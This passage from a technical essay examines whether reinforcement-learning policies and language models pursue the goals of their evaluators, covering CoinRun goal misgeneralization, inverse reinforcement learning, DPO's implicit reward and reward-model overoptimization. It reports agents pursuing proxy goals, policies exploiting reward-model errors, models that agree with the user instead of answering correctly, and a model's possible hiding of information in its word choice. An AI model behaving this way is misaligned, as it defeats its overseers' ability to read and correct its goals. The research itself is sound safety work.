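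*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) intervenes on the representations behind models' judgments by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by an adjustable strength, to the activations at a chosen layer. The models have 3 to 72 billion parameters. If a model's judgments change with the strength, the vector affects them. To show that the model has an evaluator in the sense used here, an experiment would also have to show that changing how the model rates an outcome changes which action it takes, and not just what it says about the outcome.

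Even a signal that affects behavior may not determine the model's output. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a language model's middle layers contain the correct answer and its later layers replace it, for example with one that agrees with the user.

### How much search fits in one pass?

Some alignment researchers doubt that a network could do powerful search within a single forward pass, meaning one run from input to output. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Leela's policy, for example, has to choose a move after 15 layers. A forward pass also can't loop, and it has no obvious way to explore a branch, abandon it and go back.

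Others reply that nobody knows what kind of network search requires. The usual picture, in which a program explores a tree one branch at a time, comes from handwritten software. The Sokoban results partly support this reply, because the DRC extends many paths at once. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a long-term plan in a network that keeps no internal state between steps, so it has to build the plan from scratch in every forward pass. But this network solved 59 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77 percent for the DRC. Its fixed number of layers seems to limit how good the plan can be without preventing planning.

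A second, less convincing reply is that language models imitate purposeful people so well that they must be doing something close to search. A model trained on enough text could produce the same behavior from a very large collection of learned responses.

Step-by-step reasoning largely removes the limit. Each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes becomes input for its next forward pass, so a model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can perform up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence. This lets it list options, work out their consequences and return to an earlier option, much as the DRC improves its plan during thinking steps.

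In a standard language model, what the last layers compute can reach the first layers of a later pass only through the tokens. A model doing a long search would therefore have to write out much of its work, where people could read it, unless it learned to hide information in its choice of words. An experimenter could run a simple revaluation test by changing a written assessment, such as "this route is too slow", and checking whether the final choice changes. If it doesn't, the written assessment probably didn't determine the choice.

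### Comparing the internal and external evaluators

An internal evaluator can differ from the one that trained the policy. Two objectives can lead to the same actions in training, as with the robot's green floors, and the policy may learn whichever is easier to compute. For the Sokoban network, following whichever path connects first is easier than adding up the penalty for every step.

Researchers could test for a mismatch between the DRC's internal ranking of paths and the ranking implied by the reward. The DRC's weights extend straight paths more strongly than paths that turn, so a level could offer a short route with many turns and a slightly longer one that is nearly straight. The path channels may rank the straight route higher even though the short one earns more reward. If the agent consistently took the straight route, and the numbers in its channels predicted this in advance, it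 would be following its internal ranking instead of the reward's.

A second experiment would change the internal score directly. Suppose a level has one box and two targets, and the agent normally pushes the box to the nearer target. Researchers could gradually weaken the activations that mark this target, without changing the board or the planned path, and see whether the network forms a new plan for the farther one. Erasing the mark completely would prove little, because the network might no longer detect a target there. If the network scores outcomes, it should switch targets at a predictable level of weakening, and that level should be higher when the other target is farther away.

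The same experiment should also change the critic's output, which should have no effect on the actor. If the agent responded to the internal edit but not to the change in the critic, an overseer who read the critic to learn what the agent was pursuing would be looking at the wrong evaluator.

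## When does a policy pursue a different goal from its evaluator?

A policy can end up with a different goal from its evaluator when both goals lead to the same actions throughout training, so the difference shows only in new situations. In the best-known case, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin had always been. When researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent mostly ran past it. Its critic had not learned to value the coin either, and gave its highest scores near the end wall. The researchers concluded that the actor and the critic had learned two different wrong goals. There is strong evidence that neither learned to value the coin, but weaker evidence that their goals differed from each other.

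### Reading a goal off a policy

Researchers usually have to infer a policy's goal from its actions, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. It is easiest when the policy is exactly soft-optimal, like a SAC actor that matches its target perfectly. In that case,

Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + c(s)

where c(s) is the same for every action in a state, and Q includes SAC's bonus for variety in later steps. The action probabilities don't reveal c(s), so they can't show whether the state itself is good or bad.

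Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how much freedom this leaves. Pick any number v(s) for each state. The reward function

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

then makes the observed policy soft-optimal, with v as its value function. A task with 10 states and 3 actions has 30 rewards to determine. The policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so 10 remain free.

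Some of this freedom is harmless. Suppose one reward function gives the warehouse robot 1 for delivering a box. Another gives 0.4 for entering the corridor, subtracts 0.4 if the robot leaves without delivering, and gives 0.6 for a delivery made from the corridor. Without discounting, every completed delivery has a total reward of 1 under both. The two functions differ only by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, even in a new environment.

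Other differences matter once the environment changes. Suppose the ramp leads to the north bay half the time and to the south bay otherwise. One reward function gives a reward of 1 at either bay, and another gives 2 at the north bay and 0 at the south. The ramp's expected reward is 1 under both, so we can't tell from the policy's choices which function it follows. If a repair makes the ramp always lead south, its expected reward stays at 1 under the first function but falls to 0 under the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for rewards that depend on the state reached. Wherever an action's consequences change, reward functions that fit the old policy equally well can give that action any expected reward.

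Behavior reveals nothing about rewards in states the policy can't reach. Skalse and colleagues prove this for a finite number of states, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. A policy that always takes its best action reveals even less. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a policy shows which action has the highest value but not by how much. A reward of zero everywhere would also fit, because it makes every policy optimal.

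Cao and colleagues also show that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching an agent pursue it in two sufficiently different environments. But this requires an agent that finds the best policy for each environment. A frozen policy does not adapt, so its behavior in a new environment may reflect a failure to recognize something rather than the goal it was pursuing.

### Does the policy have a goal at all?

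Cao and colleagues' formula works for any policy that gives every action some probability, including one that acts at random. Finding a reward function that fits a policy is therefore no evidence that the policy has a goal. A useful test has to check whether the goal explains the policy's behavior better than some other explanation does.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs to actions, while an "agent" takes the best actions for some goal, with occasional errors. The test averages over many possible rules and goals to find how probable the observed behavior is under each description. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, then

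P(agent | behavior) = p(behavior | agent) / (p(behavior | agent) + p(behavior | device))

In the experiments, an object moved around a grid containing four balloons. Devices could react only to the object's last move and the cell in front of it, while agents could head for any balloon. The method classified an object that went straight to a balloon as an agent, at odds of more than 900 to 1. It also classified as an agent an object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because heading for a balloon explained the route poorly but simple reactions explained it even less well. It classified an object that ran in circles as a device.

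Another object turned whenever it met a wall. The test classified it as a device, although an observer might think it wanted to avoid walls. The result depended partly on the list of goals. That list contained only the four balloons, so the test could not have identified avoiding walls as its goal.

The test compares descriptions of behavior, so it can't show what is inside the system. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero. The network plays Go well without search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of weights, so it is much shorter to describe the network as trying to win at Go. A policy can therefore have an implicit objective even if it contains no evaluator.

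MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a particular goal explains a policy. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate goal, such as reaching some cheese.
2. Work out how a soft-optimal policy for that goal would behave at every level of skill, from random to perfect.
3. Find the skill level that best predicts the actual policy's actions.
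4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess, measuring accuracy by the average log-probability of the actions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, and a random guess has −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts reliable avoidance as goal-directed.

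MEG depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the candidate goal can be "take exactly these actions". MEG also covers only the situations the policy encounters, so a researcher could not use it to tell whether the warehouse robot was delivering boxes or heading for green floors. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might separate true goals from those that only fit the training data.

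*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse's goal could be a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, depending on how finely the researcher divides up the possibilities. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the measure quickly becomes infeasible to calculate. These are good objections to a general score for how goal-directed a system is, but they matter less for a narrower question, such as whether an agent is heading for a coin or a wall, because an experimenter can put the two in different places.

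### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The coin is the only source of points. In the training levels, it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.

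The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually without the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. This definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

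Some agents will hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss it if it were invisible. The CoinRun agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have influenced the actor slightly, even though it did not determine the route.

They then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. The network could evidently learn to seek the coin, but in the original levels it earned no extra reward for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

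To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its scores for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The scores were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference. Maps of which pixels most affected the score highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

Finally, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest score just before the wall, so they reasoned that an actor with the same goal would stop there, or come back after passing through. The actor kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. They concluded that the critic's goal was to reach the wall and the actor's was to move right.

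### Did the actor and critic learn different goals?

This conclusion assumes that the critic's goal is whatever it scores highest, but a critic only forecasts reward. In training, whenever the agent neared the wall, it was about to reach the coin and end the episode. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, and ignoring the danger of dying, a coin 100 steps away is worth 9.05 points and a coin 10 steps away is worth 9.90. An accurate critic would therefore give its highest scores near the end of a training level. The 950 images show that the critic used the wrong features to make this forecast, but not that its goal was to stop at the wall.

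PPO's critic also scores states, not actions, so using its scores to choose actions requires knowing where each action leads. The permeable wall changed where moving right at the end of the level leads. In training, that move collected the coin, so a Q-function accurate for the training levels would score it highly. An agent that always followed that Q-function might well go through the wall too.

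Neither the actor nor the critic had trained on the far side of the wall, because episodes ended at the coin. The critic's lower scores there and the actor's choices were therefore both extrapolations. The two shared their convolutional layers but had separate output layers, which could easily extrapolate differently without either one representing a goal for that situation.

Training also did not require the actor to seek out states that the critic scored highly. PPO's critic serves mainly as a baseline. Its scores had some influence at λ = 0.95, but the rewards still came from collecting coins. A similar mismatch in DDPG would be more surprising, because DDPG trains its actor to maximize the critic's score.

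"Move right" may be a habit rather than a goal. *CoinRun* (2023) tested a simple program that only cycled through moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. It got the coin 55.5 percent of the time. The trained agents also avoid obstacles, but reactions such as "go right, and jump when there is an obstacle" might explain much of their behavior.

The agents-and-devices test could help settle this, and Langosco and colleagues use it in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. But they computed it only for artificial routes in a small grid. There, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that routes to the goal's old location were agent behavior. They did not compute it for the CoinRun agent, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments.

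The permeable-wall result matters for safety whether or not the actor had a goal of its own, because an overseer who expected the agent to stop where the critic's score was highest would have been wrong all 114 times.

### What would settle the question?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing whether an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. The CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not its goal. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its behavior. The test does not show what the original agent's goal was, or whether it had one.

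Three explanations remain for the actor, and the permeable wall separates only one of them from the others. Two further tests could separate all three:

| What the actor learned | Permeable wall | The route to the right-hand end begins by going left | The end wall is on the left, with open ground on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of moving right | goes through | gets stuck against the obstacle | goes right |
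| A goal of reaching the far right | goes through | takes the detour | goes right |
| A goal of reaching the end wall | stops or turns back | takes the detour | goes left |

For a fair test, the training levels should include detours and open ground, with the coin still at the right-hand end. Otherwise an agent might get stuck only because it had never learned to turn back. Researchers could also train the critic on what happens beyond the wall, then check whether the actor's choices between familiar outcomes follow the critic's scores. They would need to repeat this with many separately trained agents, because the 114 episodes are not independent training runs. A useful control would be an agent that always takes the action with the highest learned Q-value. If that agent also went through the wall, the behavior would hardly be evidence of a conflict between a policy and its evaluator.

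*CoinRun* reproduced the moved-coin result. The agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, which is consistent with either a habit or a goal. Only the original experiment appears to have shown the permeable-wall result.

More recent work suggests that some policies do have consistent preferences outside training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents with PPO to find an object of a particular shape and color in a maze. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in sequence, with only one object in each maze. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

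For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Nothing in training had required the agents' choices to be consistent in this way. The scores summarize behavior and do not show that the network contains them. The analysis also concerns the actors' choices, so it leaves open whether the critics had the same preferences.

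### Conditions for agreement

A policy trained on an evaluator's scores will adopt the behavior the evaluator scores highest if the policy can express that behavior, training covers the relevant situations, optimization converges, and the training data does not leave the goal ambiguous. Even then, the policy will agree with whatever supplied the training signal, which in PPO is mostly the reward and not the critic.

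Suppose a robot's policy can't detect people, but its evaluator penalizes the squared difference between the robot's speed and a target of 0.5 meters per second near people and 1.5 elsewhere. If people are nearby 20 percent of the time, the best single speed is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.3 meters per second. A policy that always drives at this speed is pursuing the evaluator's goal as well as it can, though an observer might infer that its goal is to drive at 1.3 meters per second. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of capability, because the policy could not have achieved the intended goal.

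In one of their own experiments, Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, in which the monsters sometimes ran out, did not make this mistake. Like the straight-line policy that did well only on its training range, the first agent failed in situations that were missing from its training.

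Situations that are rare in training can also affect the score too little to change the policy. Suppose 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels have a misplaced coin, and an agent that ignores the coin reaches it by accident in half of them. The agent still collects 99 percent of the available reward, so training that stops within 1 percent of the best score could leave it unchanged. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for returns scaled between 0 and 1. If training guarantees only a return within ε of the best, and at most a fraction ε of the levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, a policy that pursues the proxy can meet that guarantee. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is. Perfect optimization would rule that policy out if training included any such levels,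 however rare.

In one set of experiments, a mouse searched for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, around 10 percent of levels had to have the cheese elsewhere before the mouse learned to look for it. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold, but about 1 percent was enough in a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not hold for every task.

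Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to give the rare levels more weight in training. Their method selects levels with high regret, where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. If the mouse ignores misplaced cheese, levels with misplaced cheese have high regret and appear more often in training. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, this worked even when only 1 percent of the original levels had misplaced cheese. The method depends on good estimates of the best possible return, and in the task with keys and chests, one version with poor estimates did worse than ordinary training.

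A policy can also diverge from its evaluator temporarily, before optimization converges. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left standing. The agent first learned to chop quickly and destroyed nearly all the trees. Its reward then stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

When no training level distinguishes two goals, even perfect optimization doesn't determine which one the agent learns. That depends on which features the network learns most easily, and on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, seemingly preferring color to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents' apparent preferences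 for shape came from an arbitrary choice of color channel. Screens make yellow from red and green light, so an agent that detects the yellow line by its red light can also respond to a red line without having learned anything about shape. Agents that differ only in their random starting weights can therefore seem to have different goals.

Earlier training can also settle the ambiguity. When Brown and Young trained agents on one object and then another, the agents stayed attracted to features of the first object after the second stage, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's other feature. The order of training could therefore substantially change an agent's final preferences. A developer who replaces a faulty evaluator partway through training may get a policy that satisfies the new evaluator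 on the training tasks but still pursues the old goal elsewhere.

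## Do language models keep the objective of the reward model that trained them?

Language models keep part of the reward model's objective. In theory, comparing a trained model's probabilities with those of the model before this training recovers every difference between the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt. In practice, trained models reproduce these differences imperfectly, and they often give a higher probability to the answer that people liked less. The trained model also generates answers without using the reward model, so changing the reward model's scores has no effect until someone retrains the language model.

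### How scores become probabilities

The language model is the policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and its action is the next token. A reward model usually scores finished answers to open-ended requests. For mathematics or code, the scorer can be a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. Some methods add a critic, which predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, but the critic changes along with the policy, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains.

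Developers train a reward model r on pairs of answers that people have compared. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the reward for y₁ is 0.2 higher than the reward for y₂, then about 55 percent of people would prefer y₁.

Training on these scores usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective for a prompt x as

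E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

where the average is over answers y that the policy π writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. To find the best policy, write out the KL term and collect everything under one average:

E[r(x, y) − β log π(y|x) + β log π_ref(y|x)]

Now define a new policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

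where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match. The optimum is therefore π*. It has the same form as soft actor-critic's target, with the reference model's probabilities as the starting point.

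Rearranging the formula recovers the reward from the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the policy shows how those answers compare but not how good they are overall. The same limit applies when observers infer goals from behavior.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose, uses this result to skip the reward model. People's preferences depend only on differences in reward, so Z(x) cancels. For each pair with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO adjusts the language model to reduce

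−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

DPO's loss is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and it matched or beat PPO at summarization and dialogue.

### Why a trained model can still prefer the worse answer

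Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, the better one scores 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. Optimal training multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model was 20 times as likely to give the worse answer, the trained model is still about 2.7 times as likely to give it. The trained model gives the better answer 27 percent of the time, up from about 5 percent. Its implicit reward still ranks the answers correctly, because the difference between them is β times the log of the factor by which the odds changed, which is 0.2.

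The policy is working correctly here, because it maximizes the reward minus the penalty. With β below about 0.067, it would favor the better answer.

Real answers are much longer, so the odds can be far greater than 20 to 1. If one answer is 50 tokens longer than another, and the model gives each extra token a probability of one half, the longer answer starts out about 10¹⁵ times less likely. At β = 0.1, it becomes more likely than the shorter one only if its reward is at least 3.47 higher, which means about 97 percent of people prefer it.

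In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often trained models give the preferred answer the higher probability. Most of the models they tested did so less than 60 percent of the time on common preference datasets. For one dataset, AlpacaFarm, they also calculated how often a perfectly trained model would do so, using the formula for π* and the share of raters who preferred each answer. This ideal rate depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of β values.

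| Model | Actual | Ideal | Actual, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The KL penalty therefore explains only a small part of the failure. Chen and colleagues also trained three models with DPO and tracked how they ranked 1,000 of the training pairs as training progressed. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had corrected less than 10 percent of the initially wrong rankings by the time the loss on new data was lowest. It mostly widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

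They also prove that if the reference model makes the rejected answer eᶜ times as likely as the preferred one, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). The loss starts at 0.693. At β = 0.1, it must fall to 0.555 to correct the 20-to-1 preference and to 0.031 to correct the pair that differs by 50 tokens. Training usually stops long before the loss on hard pairs gets that low.

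A model with low ranking accuracy can still write good answers, since it might rarely write either answer in a pair. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to another model's. Both rose early in DPO training. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising, but the judge preferred its answers less often.

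### How well does the implicit reward generalize?

If a language model fully absorbed the preferences it was trained on, its implicit reward should judge unfamiliar answers about as accurately as an explicit reward model trained on the same data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two, using three language models of 2 or 7 billion parameters and three training datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52 percent of experiments on new examples from the training dataset, but over 90 percent of the time on examples from other datasets. When the dataset changed, the implicit model's accuracy fell by 3 percent on average and by 7 percent at most.

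These differences affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a small model, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to label the new answers. Before these rounds, a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 10.1 percent of the time. Afterward, the rate was 13.9 percent with the explicit reward and 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disproves one proposed explanation, that the implicit reward model has a harder job because it has to generate good answers as well as recognize them. The paper proves that a model can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising its total probability of answering correctly by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With the earlier numbers, a model that solves a problem once in a million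 tries could learn to rank every correct solution above every incorrect one and still solve the problem only about seven times in a million.

An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, confirmed this. Such routes are generally hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward model generated no correct routes, yet it told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 percent accuracy on new examples, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0 percent.

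Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how the two models compute a score. An explicit reward model computes it from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. If training raises the probability of "yes" at the start of an answer, it must lower the probability of other openings, possibly including "certainly", so the implicit reward for an equally good answer that starts with "certainly" can fall.

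In a controlled test, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to score four ways of expressing agreement above four ways of expressing disagreement. Both were perfectly accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit model remained perfectly accurate, but the implicit model's accuracy was only about 2 percent. A score so far below the 50 percent expected by chance means that training had reversed the implicit model's ranking for the new wordings.

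With realistic data and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Similar problems, different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
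| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit model did better in the third row, so the explicit one does not always generalize better. Razin and colleagues say other factors must also matter. Their results show that two evaluators that learn from the same preferences can disagree about new text. An overseer who trains an explicit reward model on a DPO dataset and inspects its scores may therefore be misled about what the DPO model learned.

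### Selecting answers versus training on their scores

A developer can use a reward model without training the language model on it. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The reward model stays separate and still determines which answer is returned, so a company that finds it overrates flattery can correct the scores without retraining the language model.

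Best-of-n takes n times as much compute per answer, and it can only choose from what the starting model writes. If that model produces a good answer once in 1,000 tries, a sample of 16 will include one only 1.6 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can build on a rare success, or on a rare exploit of the reward model, because each update makes similar answers more common in the next batch.

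*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared how best-of-n and PPO exploit errors in a reward model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters provided "gold" scores in place of people's true preferences. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy with each method and checked the gold score.

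With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold scores followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that differ between the methods. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples, then fall to 1.16 with 60,000.

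In experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence from that model is a poor way to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, both exploited the reward model in a similar pattern, although PPO reached a slightly higher peak gold score. Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced this exploitation. Larger policies gained less from optimization but did not exploit the reward model more.

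The KL penalty gave surprisingly little protection. It raised the proxy score that PPO reached at a given distance from the starting model, but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated an evaluator whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Choosing the best of 4,096 answers by these scores gave 50.2 percent of the improvement a perfect evaluator would have given, and more samples always helped. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed therefore suggests that a reward model's errors are worse among the answers it scores highest.

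Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, each answer's true quality is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_q, and M comparisons provide the only information about it. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

σ_q √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

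where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many samples.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula's shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in gold scores. It held for best-of-n and for policy tilting, which shifts probability toward answers with higher scores.

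### Can a language model judge better than it writes?

The same language model can also act as the evaluator by writing several answers and picking the one it judges best. If the answers it picks are better on average than the answers it writes when it gives only one, researchers say the model has a generation-verification gap. This means the model has information about quality that it doesn't fully use when it writes.

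*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) finds this gap in creative writing, where no program can check the result. The gap grew with the number of samples, and it was larger for the language model Qwen3-8B than for the smaller Qwen3-4B at every number of samples. Training the model with its own judgments as the reward also improved its writing. Such training distills selection into the policy, much as AlphaZero distills its search.

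The gap does not always appear. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to each fact. An earlier study found no gap on a set of factual questions, possibly because the model already knew those facts well enough to state them. *The Future of Facts* also cites work on other tasks in which models generate better than they verify. Developers who rely on a model to check its own work therefore need to measure the gap on their particular task.

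As with the internal reward signals described earlier, a generation-verification gap does not show that a model judges its options while it writes.

### Reusing the critic

Developers normally delete PPO's critic after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide writing. Before each token, their system runs an AlphaZero-style tree search in which the trained language model proposes continuations and the critic scores them. They compared it with sampling from the same language model:

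| Measure | Language model alone | With critic and search |
|---|---|---|
| Made a negative text continue positively | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Made a positive text continue negatively | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of the worst toxicity score per prompt (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Reward model's score for chatbot answers | 1.718 | 1.753 |

The critic and search evidently added something that PPO had not put into the policy. On the sentiment tasks, searching was more effective than training the policy four times as long. The gain was much smaller for chatbots, though people also preferred the chatbot answers from the search slightly more often.

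Best-of-n with 50 samples hardly helped on sentiment. This result may understate how well best-of-n works, because the critic picked the best sample, and a reward model that scores finished text is the more usual choice. Within the search, however, the critic worked better than the reward model, which had not learned to score unfinished text. The main drawback of the search is that, with 50 simulations per token, it is up to about 100 times slower than ordinary sampling, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this.

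### Training without a critic

Most developers have gone in the other direction and stopped training a critic at all. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and gives answer i the advantage

(rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO can't distinguish the step that solved a problem from the steps around it. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are incorrect, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

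GRPO became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. By June 2026, methods without a critic were the default for language models, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). One reason is that they need less memory, since a critic is typically as large as the language model. The same survey found that the remaining actor-critic methods use the critic only to reduce noise, as PPO does. None trains the language model to maximize the critic's score, as soft actor-critic does.

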